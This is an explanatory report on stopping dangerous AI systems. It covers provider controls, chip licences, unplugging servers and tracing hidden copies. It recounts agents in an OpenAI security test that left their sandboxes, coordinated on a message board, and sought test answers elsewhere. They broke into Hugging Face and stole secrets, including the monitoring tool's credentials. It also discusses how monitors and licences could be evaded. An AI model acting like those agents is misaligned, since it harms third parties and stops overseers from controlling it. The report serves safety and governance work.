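Developers who trust an emergency shutdown tool might release more dangerous systems, and politicians might see less need for other rules. In September 2026, Axios reported that President Trump had said we "always have something to stop them", apparently hinting at kill switches. His remark suggests what such confidence might sound like, but it doesn't show that anyone has taken a greater risk.

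In the example, a tool that prevents 30% of the harm leaves 70%. If developers responded by taking risks that made disasters 43% more likely, the expected harm would return to its original level, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Any damage from false alarms would add to that.

Nobody knows how developers would respond to having a shutdown tool. The temptation to rely on it and relax other safeguards is probably stronger with a narrow tool than with a broad one, because no company would plan its releases around being able to black out a region. Regulators could refuse to let developers relax other safeguards because they have a shutdown tool. They could also require regular drills and publish the results. If the tool missed a third of an AI system's copies in a drill, developers would find it harder to treat it as a guarantee.

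### AI systems embedded in vital services

An AI, or the company that owns it, could make a shutdown very damaging by making the AI essential to hospitals, banks or power networks. This could happen through ordinary sales to such customers, without any sinister plan by the company. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme version "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over many years and lose the skills they would need to manage without it.

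Harm from losing the AI itself weakens the case for narrow tools more than the case for broad ones. Suppose that switching off the AI would interrupt vital services and cause $50 billion of harm to the people who rely on them. The narrow shutdown in the example would then cost $51 billion instead of $1 billion, and the probability needed to justify it would rise from 0.3% to 17%. The cost of the broad shutdown may already include the loss of those services, in which case its threshold would stay at 20% and the narrow tool would lose nearly all its advantage.

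Tested fallbacks are the most direct answer, because they reduce the harm to those who depend on the AI, however it is stopped. Regulators could also limit how much a vital service relies on a single system, although this would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

A fast shutdown helps when the AI embeds itself after escaping. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has become independent but has not yet set up copies elsewhere. A shutdown during this window would prevent the most harm and cause the least collateral damage, so a tool that already exists is far more useful than one that takes a week to build. Having a tool ready does not give this advantage if thousands of customers had adopted the AI before anybody knew it was dangerous.

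### Spending on prevention and resilience

The same money might do more good if developers spent it on preventing AI systems from escaping. In the example of the 100 alarms, the narrow tool prevents $300 billion of harm at a cost of $100 billion in collateral damage, a net gain of $200 billion. A prevention programme that halved the chance of each alarm being real would prevent $500 billion of harm and cause no collateral damage. It would also reduce the tool's net gain to $50 billion, because there would be half as many real emergencies but the same number of alarms.

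These figures favour prevention if the two cost about the same and the risk can be halved, which may be optimistic. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents". Perrow argued that when the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen whatever safety devices the designers install. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents regularly, partly because companies are adding them to already complex systems. If so, prevention will always leave some emergencies for other measures to handle.

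Jackson recommends investing in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand disruption and recover from it. Resilience may compete with narrow shutdown tools for funding more seriously than prevention does. Backup systems and emergency supplies limit the damage from a rogue AI and from any shutdown used against it, but also from storms and ordinary breakdowns, which a narrow shutdown tool does not address. On the other hand, some narrow tools may be very cheap, particularly where a company can already suspend accounts and only needs to practise doing so quickly.

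### Broad shutdowns as a last resort

Narrow tools cannot fully replace broad ones. Responders may not know where the copies are, or the AI may have disabled the narrow tool. In the example, the broad shutdown is also the better choice once the probability passes about 50%. Vermeer's doubts about the most extreme measures are a reason to use them only when no other option is left, and Gruetzemacher likewise places shutting down power and other critical infrastructure at the top of the escalation ladder.

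Trying the narrow tool first can itself be costly. A failed attempt might warn the AI, and it would certainly use up time. If the probability is 60% and the broad shutdown becomes less effective at the rate in the earlier table, six hours spent on a narrow attempt that fails would cost

0.6 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $30 billion.

A successful narrow shutdown could spare the country $100 billion of collateral damage. Responders could reduce the harm from a failed attempt by preparing the broad shutdown while they attempt the narrow one, and by agreeing beforehand how long to wait before using the broad one.

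## Stopping one model, account or agent at its provider

A model's provider, the company whose computers run it for customers, already has some of the narrowest shutdown tools. An agent's harness has to send a new inference request for every step, so the provider can halt the agent by refusing the next request. This does not require the agent's cooperation, and other customers may never notice.

When a provider refuses an agent's requests, it stops only the model. Programs the agent has started keep running, its passwords still work, and the harness still has its notes. If the harness can reach another provider's model, it can continue the work from where it stopped.

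### From one session to all inference

A provider can cut off a single session, all its customers, or something in between. The times below are rough estimates for a provider that has already built the necessary software.

| Control | What the provider must know | Time to act | What survives | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | Which session is dangerous | Seconds | The account, the harness and its notes | Usually nobody |
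| Revoke credentials | Which credentials the agent holds | Seconds to hours | The running model, and any credentials nobody listed | People and software that share the credentials |
| Suspend an account or a pattern of use | Whose requests they are, or what they have in common | Minutes | Accounts under other names | The account's other users, or customers who fit the pattern |
| Slow the service | Roughly where the dangerous requests come from | Minutes | The agent, working more slowly | Heavy users |
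| Disable a capability | What the agent needs in order to do harm | Minutes for a tool, days for a new filter | Everything else the model can do | Customers with a legitimate use for it |
| Withdraw a model version | Which version is at fault and everywhere it runs | Minutes to days | Overlooked copies, and other versions with the same fault | Every customer of that version |
| Stop all inference | Only that one of its models is dangerous | Minutes | Copies outside the provider | Every customer, including those on a fallback from the same provider |

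Ending a session is precise, but the harness can open another one and resume from its notes. Responders will often need to block the agent's credentials as well. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

Suspending one account can cut off thousands of people if the account belongs to a large company. A provider can also suspend every account that matches a pattern of use, such as sending the same unusual commands. This can catch an attacker who has opened many accounts, but it will also catch some security researchers.

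Slowing the service gives the provider more time to respond without cutting anybody off. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the four and a half days of the July 2026 attack. If each action had needed one request, and OpenAI had limited the agents to a total of ten requests an hour, those actions would have taken 73 days. The limit would have had to cover all the agents together, because they were working in many sessions at once and a separate limit for each session would have slowed them much less.

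Disabling a capability can hinder the people fighting an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines. The providers' safeguards were permanent, but a filter added hurriedly in an emergency would probably block investigators more often.

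Withdrawing a model version is easiest before many people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, which affected only a few employees, and restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

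The July incident began in a security test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the agents without some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that had no direct internet access but could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents used the store to leave one another messages, and exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet.

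The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test, but the on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package store. The next day, responders found that somebody had administrator access to the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

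The repair on 5 and 6 July quickly closed only the routes that responders knew about, and the same model then resumed the same impossible tasks and found new routes.

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

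Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. It detected the attack, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It did not know which model was behind the attack, so it could not have asked the provider to switch that model off. OpenAI did not know either. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

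Because nobody had stopped inference, the agents kept working, and between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security staff received an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and began stopping the test more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, and took full control of a server.

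On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files, but Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised from this exchange that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it missed

OpenAI's response moved from narrow controls to broad ones over more than three weeks:

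| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The package store and the agents' credentials | The model and the test, which resumed two days later |
| 19 July | Active runs of the test | New runs, until the next day |
| 20 July | All new runs, 22 administrator accounts the agents had made, 311 message-board folders and sandboxes' outbound connections | Other work using the same models |
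| 23–25 July | All known work using the main model's family, then all training and inference on that model and its derivatives | A little-used saved version from the same family |
| 29 July | The overlooked version | None that OpenAI has reported |

The overlooked version shows why a provider needs a complete list of a model's versions to withdraw it. OpenAI owned all the computers involved and had the whole company working on the problem, but still took six days to find a version that staff had missed. There is no sign that this version did any harm in that time.

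Stopping only the main model would also have left other agents to continue the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used the message board too, and one of them reproduced an attack on Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, agents running on another model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the package store, along with code for using it. A signing key lets its holder make new credentials that a system accepts as genuine. Revoking credentials one at a time doesn't stop an agent that has the key, so responders have to replace the key itself.

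Some of the agents' software could also have kept running after the agents stopped. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands. If OpenAI had stopped inference on 12 July, the program would have kept checking, and anyone who could write to the dataset could have taken over the program, so Hugging Face would still have had to clean its servers.

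OpenAI's customers lost no service, so the response caused little collateral damage outside the company, but it was much less selective internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused inference on its most advanced models for research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then cleared each type of work individually. It also paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks. Many of the paused projects had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI could accept this disruption because only a small number of its own staff used the main model. If a public model had driven the attack, an equally broad response would have disrupted service for its customers.

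### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI then changed how it decides to stop an agent. Under the plan it had published by September 2026, automated monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, responders knew that the suspicious activity came from the test and let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it because the activity was real.

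OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If staff had then followed the 30-minute rule, they would have prevented the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an attack it had already studied, and the next one may look different. OpenAI had also used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

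An agent can also do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, the agents would take about 160 actions in that hour. OpenAI is working on stopping tests automatically when staff do not answer a page, and it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. It told two members of Congress much the same, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

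The new arrangements soon worked badly in a real emergency. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that another agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September and reports that the kill switch failed.

### Control Room

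In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site also known as ifeng, explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. The next time that job asks for inference, the software running the model checks whether it still has permission.
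3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. An agent working at the pace of the July attack would take one or two actions in that time. Control Room therefore nearly eliminates the delay in carrying out a decision, but making the decision may still take half an hour or more.

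If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it governs until the service returns, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it. But an ordinary fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, which the system now covers. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but a provider that used the same default for hospitals would need a fallback that did not depend on the same system.

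OpenAI is extending Control Room to its other research. The company says its customer-facing services run on a more centralised design and already have emergency procedures for taking a model down.

Other laboratories appear to have published much less about how they would stop a model in an emergency. According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. Delaying a single action is a narrow response that gives a person time to look before anything irreversible happens. But it works only if the system notices the action, and Anthropic's monitors missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials.

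### Where the provider's control ends

As far as OpenAI's report shows, the agents in July depended on OpenAI's computers for every inference request, so OpenAI could have stopped them all if it had known in time. A provider doesn't have this power over copies that run elsewhere.

A company that licenses a model's weights may run them on its own machines. The original developer can then stop the model only if the licence or the software gives it a way to, and in the Brown University illustration neither did. A thief with a copy of the weights has no reason to include an off switch. Tightening security after a theft protects the remaining copies but not the stolen one, which responders would have to find on somebody else's computer.

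Open-weight models, which anyone can download, pose the same problem on a larger scale. A hosting company can suspend a customer who misuses one, but the customer can download the model and run it privately. If the developer withdraws a version, people who already have the file can keep using it. This helped Hugging Face during its investigation, because no provider could block its analysis, but it would also help an attacker. OpenAI expects open models to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents, so provider-level controls may cover a shrinking share of dangerous agents.

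Even when the provider runs the model, the agent may hold accounts the provider doesn't know about. In July, the agents found leaked credentials on public websites and kept stolen data and attack tools on another company's storage service. OpenAI could close accounts on its own systems, but it had to ask other companies to deal with theirs. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about new evidence that the campaign was larger than the company had disclosed and that agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate. If that is right, a list of accounts based on OpenAI's first disclosure would have been incomplete.

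Customers and partners also run agents in environments that the provider cannot see. On 29 July, the security-testing firm Irregular told OpenAI about tests in which models were supposed to attack a simulated target. Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI could presumably have refused the model's requests, but the attack may have looked to OpenAI just like the planned exercise.

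## Stopping particular chips and servers

When a developer cannot stop a dangerous agent, whoever operates the servers that hold the model can still stop it by switching them off. In the Brown University example, those would be the racks the firm rents.

### Unplugging servers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to shut down chips in an emergency. An operator can unplug an entire data centre, including its backup power supply, or only certain chips and servers. Scher and Thiergart warn that unplugging the whole site would also stop any important non-AI computing there, so they too favour keeping AI and non-AI computing apart. Unplugging only the agent's servers avoids most of that harm, even in a shared building.

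A large AI server typically holds eight chips and has several power supplies on separate feeds, so unplugging one cord may not stop it. Most servers also contain a small management computer that lets staff switch them off remotely within seconds. An agent that had broken into the management network might be able to switch the servers back on, unless staff had also unplugged all their power cords.

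Switching off a server also destroys any evidence in its memory, such as stolen passwords or the addresses of other copies. Responders who have time might first disconnect the server from the network, then copy its memory and cut the power.

Somebody also has to check that the right machines are off. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, inspections or measurements of power and cooling. Their plainest example of proof is AI chips piled on a table instead of installed in server racks. Power readings are most useful close to the server. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW of data-centre power with about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which implies about 8 kW for an eight-chip server. A meter on the rack would easily register one such server being switched off, but the drop would be only 0.03% of a 25 MW building's load.

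### Isolating a cluster's network

A cluster is a group of servers with fast connections between them, so that many chips can work on one model. If the operator cuts the cluster's links to the outside, the model keeps running but can no longer send commands or copy itself elsewhere. Coverage is zero because no copy has stopped, but most of the harm may stop. After a false alarm, the operator can reconnect the cluster with the work in its memory intact. Until then, every customer who reaches the cluster over those links loses service.

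Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting connections without cutting them. An operator could arrange chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. This would obstruct large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data, but still allow inference, which sends out little more than text.

Such limits would be a poor way to stop an agent, because it needs only inference. They would do more to stop it from copying its weights, since one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave the pod at one megabit per second. But the same link could carry over 100,000 characters of commands every second, so the operator would have to disconnect the pod completely to protect the agent's victims.

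### How a chip licence works

Unplugging a server requires access to the building. Several researchers have proposed chips that run only while they hold a valid operating licence, which would let an authority stop a chip without going near it. The chip has to stop by itself when its licence expires, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place (Petrie, 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*).

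An earlier design, from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, would add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. The licence is a small file. It names one chip, gives the number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) for which the chip may run, and has a serial number. The process goes as follows:

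1. The chip's owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator and applies for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs the licence with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.
3. The chip checks that the licence names it, that the signature is genuine and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used.
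4. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence, and it refuses to compute until it has one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the licence can arrive over a network or on a storage device, so the scheme can also work for chips with no internet connection. Petrie would not let chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve applications to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver the licences for the regulator.

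The chip does not have to stop completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either a shutdown or reduced capacity, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND proposal in which performance falls to 1%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took an action every 22 seconds on average. If inference had taken up all that time, each action at 1% performance would have taken about 37 minutes. This delay would help the defenders a great deal, but the agents would still be running, and they could regain their speed by seizing a hundred times as many chips.

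### How long a withdrawal takes

Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use up in about 6.6 days. If a regulator stopped issuing licences to a group of chips that had renewed at different times, the average chip would run for another 3.3 days. Three spare licences in storage could keep a chip running for almost three weeks longer.

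A delay of days may be acceptable for enforcing export controls, the purpose Petrie designed the licence for, but it is far too long for an emergency like the one in July, when agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

Shorter licences would stop an agent sooner, but so would a broken connection that kept the chip from renewing, even if the regulator had not refused. The table assumes that chips hold no spare licences and renew only when the current one runs out.

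| Length of licence | Average wait after a withdrawal | Effect of a six-hour failure of the licensing service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | All chips stop within a minute |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | All chips stop within an hour |
| 1 day | 12 hours | A quarter of chips stop |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | About 4% of chips stop |

Nitzberg's suggestion of a message every minute matches the first row. Renewing early would protect chips against short failures, but they would then take longer to stop after a withdrawal.

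Interrupting the power could make a withdrawal take effect immediately, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off. With the firmware design, a spare licence in storage would let the chip start again, but in the 2025 design each licence is tied to a random number that the chip has just generated, so an old licence is useless after a restart. The 2025 design would therefore prevent servers that restart automatically from bringing the agent back, which is one of the problems with cutting power to a data centre.

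### Ways to cheat

An owner could try to install older firmware that doesn't require a licence, reuse a licence, copy one licence to thousands of chips or interfere with the meter that counts cycles. Petrie's defences against most of these rely on security features that many chips already have. The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, records the oldest version it may run, and stores its identity number where the owner can't easily change it. To prevent owners from stockpiling licences, the regulator could demand proof that a chip has used its previous licence before issuing another.

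Someone with the right equipment could still modify the chip itself. Petrie's 2025 design would make this much harder by building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat the work on every chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

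These defences mainly guard against owners who want to use chips without permission. A rogue agent cannot cut into a chip, but it may be good at deception. In the Brown illustration, the agent works under a firm's verified account, and a regulator would probably keep renewing that firm's licences until somebody became suspicious. The agent might also try to steal the regulator's key. The agents in July obtained a signing key at OpenAI, though a regulator would presumably guard its key more carefully.

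### Finding the right chips

Responders need to know which chips the agent is using before they can unplug a server or withdraw a licence. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest tracing a rogue system through its internet address. In their optimistic scenario, the system has reached only a few data centres, which responders can easily find and shut down. They warn that tracing could be effectively impossible in other cases, for example if many copies were running on personal computers.

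An internet address may lead only to a hosting company or a building. Chip records could also show who owns the hardware there and whom to call. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which owners would list their chips and where each one is located, and update the entry after each sale. They estimated in 2024 that setting up the registry would take less than a year.

Public information identifies the owners of most advanced AI chips, but few of the chips' locations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15%. It looked only for large sites, and a government could learn more by asking the owners. But even a registry that covered 99% of the chips would miss about 200,000. If one copy of a model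 needs eight chips, the missing chips could run 25,000 copies.

A chip could also help prove its location. Servers at known places send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

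This method is much better suited to catching smugglers than to finding a server in an emergency. According to CSET, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius has more than twice the area of Loudoun County, which has a huge cluster of data centres. Officials could usually use the reading to determine which country's courts to approach, but they would need the owner's records to find the building and rack.

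### Chips that serve many customers

Stopping chips works best when only the agent is running on them. If someone steals a model's weights and runs one copy on eight rented chips, switching off those chips stops that copy without disrupting anyone else.

Suppose the agent is an ordinary customer of a provider that runs 1,000 copies of the same model on 8,000 chips. Each copy serves 200 customers at once, and the provider sends each new request to whichever copy is free. Switching off the eight chips running the copy that handled the agent's last request would interrupt 199 other customers, and the agent's next request would go to another copy. To stop the agent by switching off chips, the provider would have to switch off all 8,000 and cut off all 200,000 customers. Suspending the agent's account would be far better, because the other customers would keep their service.

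During training, thousands of chips work on the same job and regularly wait for one another, so disconnecting a few servers can halt the whole run. However, the developer can usually restart it from a saved version on spare machines.

Licences could apply to workloads instead of whole chips. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would run only jobs a regulator had approved, such as inference on a named model. If that model proved dangerous, the regulator could withdraw its approval while the chips kept running other approved jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that checks which let permitted work continue would make complete shutdowns less necessary and so increase political support for controls. This is plausible, since officials might prefer narrower tools in general.

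But an approved model can still be misused. The chip performs much the same calculations whether the model is helping a security researcher or breaking into a hospital's computers, so it cannot identify dangerous customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is performing dangerous inference. Ansari reports that software has recognised training jobs with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

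If the chip blocks only models that a regulator has listed as dangerous, a small change to the weights might let a banned model through. Allowing only approved models would stop the altered version, but it would also stop every harmless model that nobody had yet submitted for approval. Scher and Thiergart add that a regulator might need extensive access to developers' secret methods to judge the models it was approving.

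### What exists in late 2026

Operators can already unplug servers and isolate clusters, and cloud companies can withdraw chips from a customer. Chip licences remain on paper.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Unplugging servers or isolating a cluster | In use |
| Withdrawing a cloud customer's access to chips | In use; Ansari rates it deployable |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Ansari expects it to need engineering but no new research |
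| Licences through firmware | A published design, with no known deployment on AI chips |
| Off-switches built into chips | Ansari finds no working prototype |
| Approval of individual workloads | Scher and Thiergart estimated two to five years in 2024 |

In 2024, Petrie thought manufacturers could add firmware licences to existing chips within a year. The main obstacle since then seems to have been manufacturers' willingness to do it. Intel already sells processor features that customers unlock by paying, and in 2021 NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, restricted some of its products to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Off-switches in the hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips had them. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the switches would become common between mid-2032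 and 2035.

Tracking chips has advanced further than stopping them. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where chips are. It has not given a start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's figure for the worldwide total. When NVIDIA introduced the software, the company described it as read-only and unable to change how a chip operates, so it could help responders find a chip but not stop it.

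Congress may soon make chip tracking compulsory. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included the Chip Security Act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The draft act would accept site inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

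### The dispute over remote disabling

NVIDIA objects much more strongly to remote off switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, the company argued that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It said that hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use its chips, and that one flaw in a switch could affect them all. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The US government promoted the device in 1993, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

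NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, but the danger is real. A tool for stopping one chip at a time could cause a very broad shutdown if someone disabled the licensing service or destroyed its keys.

Petrie's designs partly address the objection. They are for data-centre AI chips, so they need not affect a chip inside a scanner, although a hospital that used AI through the cloud would still depend on data-centre chips. The chips also have no "off" command for a hacker to send. An attacker would have to block renewals until the licences ran out. If licences lasted several days, the regulator would have time to restore the renewal service or deliver new licences by satellite link or on storage devices. Keeping copies of the keys in several places would guard against their destruction, and using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from losing one.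 A thief could use a stolen key to keep chips running, but not to turn them off.

The longer licences that protect hospitals would also give a rogue agent days to keep operating. Petrie also concedes that a faulty security block could stop legitimate work, and proposes testing it the way manufacturers test other parts of a chip.

Requiring several signatures involves a similar conflict. If nine regulators share control of the licences, the number who must sign determines both how hard it is to forge a licence and how easy it is to stop the chips:

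| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a licence | Regulators who can stop the chips by not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | All 9 together |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | Any 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | Any 1 |

Requiring signatures from all nine regulators gives the best protection against forgery, but it lets any one regulator, or anyone who disables that regulator's systems, shut down every chip. If only six signatures are required, four regulators acting together could order an emergency shutdown, and an attacker would have to disable four regulators' systems to cause one.

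Sharing control among governments may also be politically necessary. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because many states would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computers. China's internet regulator already summoned NVIDIA in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained secret access, according to PC Gamer, and NVIDIA denied that they did. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that the original US Chip Security Act left room for remote kill switches later. If the prospect of a kill switch drove foreign buyers to other suppliers, responders could remotely disable fewer of the chips abroad, where they are least able to send someone to turn them off.

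## Removing copies from other people's computers

A dangerous AI may have copies on computers that neither its developer nor a cooperative data centre controls. It could rent servers under a false name from a hosting company that does few checks on its customers, or break into machines belonging to a university or a dental practice, whose owners may not know it is there. To stop these copies, responders have to find each machine and then either get its owner to delete the copy or delete it remotely.

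Once responders know which computers hold a copy, deleting the program can be even more selective than switching the machines off, because the owners can continue their other work.

### Tracing the copies

A hidden copy still uses chips, electricity and a network connection, and various companies keep records that might reveal it.

| Trace | Who holds it | What might reveal a copy | When it fails |
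|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | One source of money behind several server accounts | The copy runs on a hijacked machine and pays nothing |
| Hosting records | Hosting and cloud companies | A customer with a false identity, or one whose usage suddenly jumps | The host keeps poor records or ignores requests |
| Network traffic | Internet providers, companies' security teams | A huge download, or regular contact with an address the AI uses | The copy sends only short encrypted messages |
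| Hardware records | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Powerful chips at a place with no obvious use for them | The copy uses ordinary computers, or chips that changed hands without a record |

Investigators would probably start from one copy and work outwards. If they seized a rented server, its payment account might lead them to other servers, and its traffic might lead them to the machines it had contacted. This would work badly if the copies shared no accounts and never communicated.

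Hardware records help least with ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues consider tracking chip shipments technically ready, but they put monitoring consumer computers in their lowest category, for measures that have no working prototype. They warn that controlling powerful models could become impossible once they have spread.

Every trace will also flag some computers that hold no copies. Suppose 1,000 copies are hiding among 100 million computers, and a traffic test detects 99% of the copies but wrongly flags one in every thousand other computers. The test would flag 990 copies and about 100,000 other machines. If responders disconnected everything it flagged, selectivity would be about 1%.

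A second test of the same quality would reduce the 100,000 innocent machines to about 100 and still catch 980 copies, raising selectivity to 91%. But these figures hold only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A researcher who legitimately runs a large model at home might fail both tests, one because of the download and the other because of the powerful chips.

### The PlugX removal

The closest real-world evidence comes from botnets, networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely. PlugX is malicious software that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal files. One version spread on flash drives, and every computer it infected contacted the same internet address for instructions.

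The hackers had apparently abandoned that address by September 2023, when researchers at the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that 2.5 million different IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it over the next six months, though only 90,000 to 100,000 did on any given day. Because the infected machines contacted the address on their own, the defenders didn't have to search for them.

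PlugX also had a built-in self-delete command, which the server could trigger with a single reply. But sending that reply meant running a command on a stranger's computer, which raised legal questions. Sekoia gave its data to authorities in the affected countries and left the decision to them, according to SecurityWeek. The first US warrant came on 28 August 2024, eleven months after the takeover.

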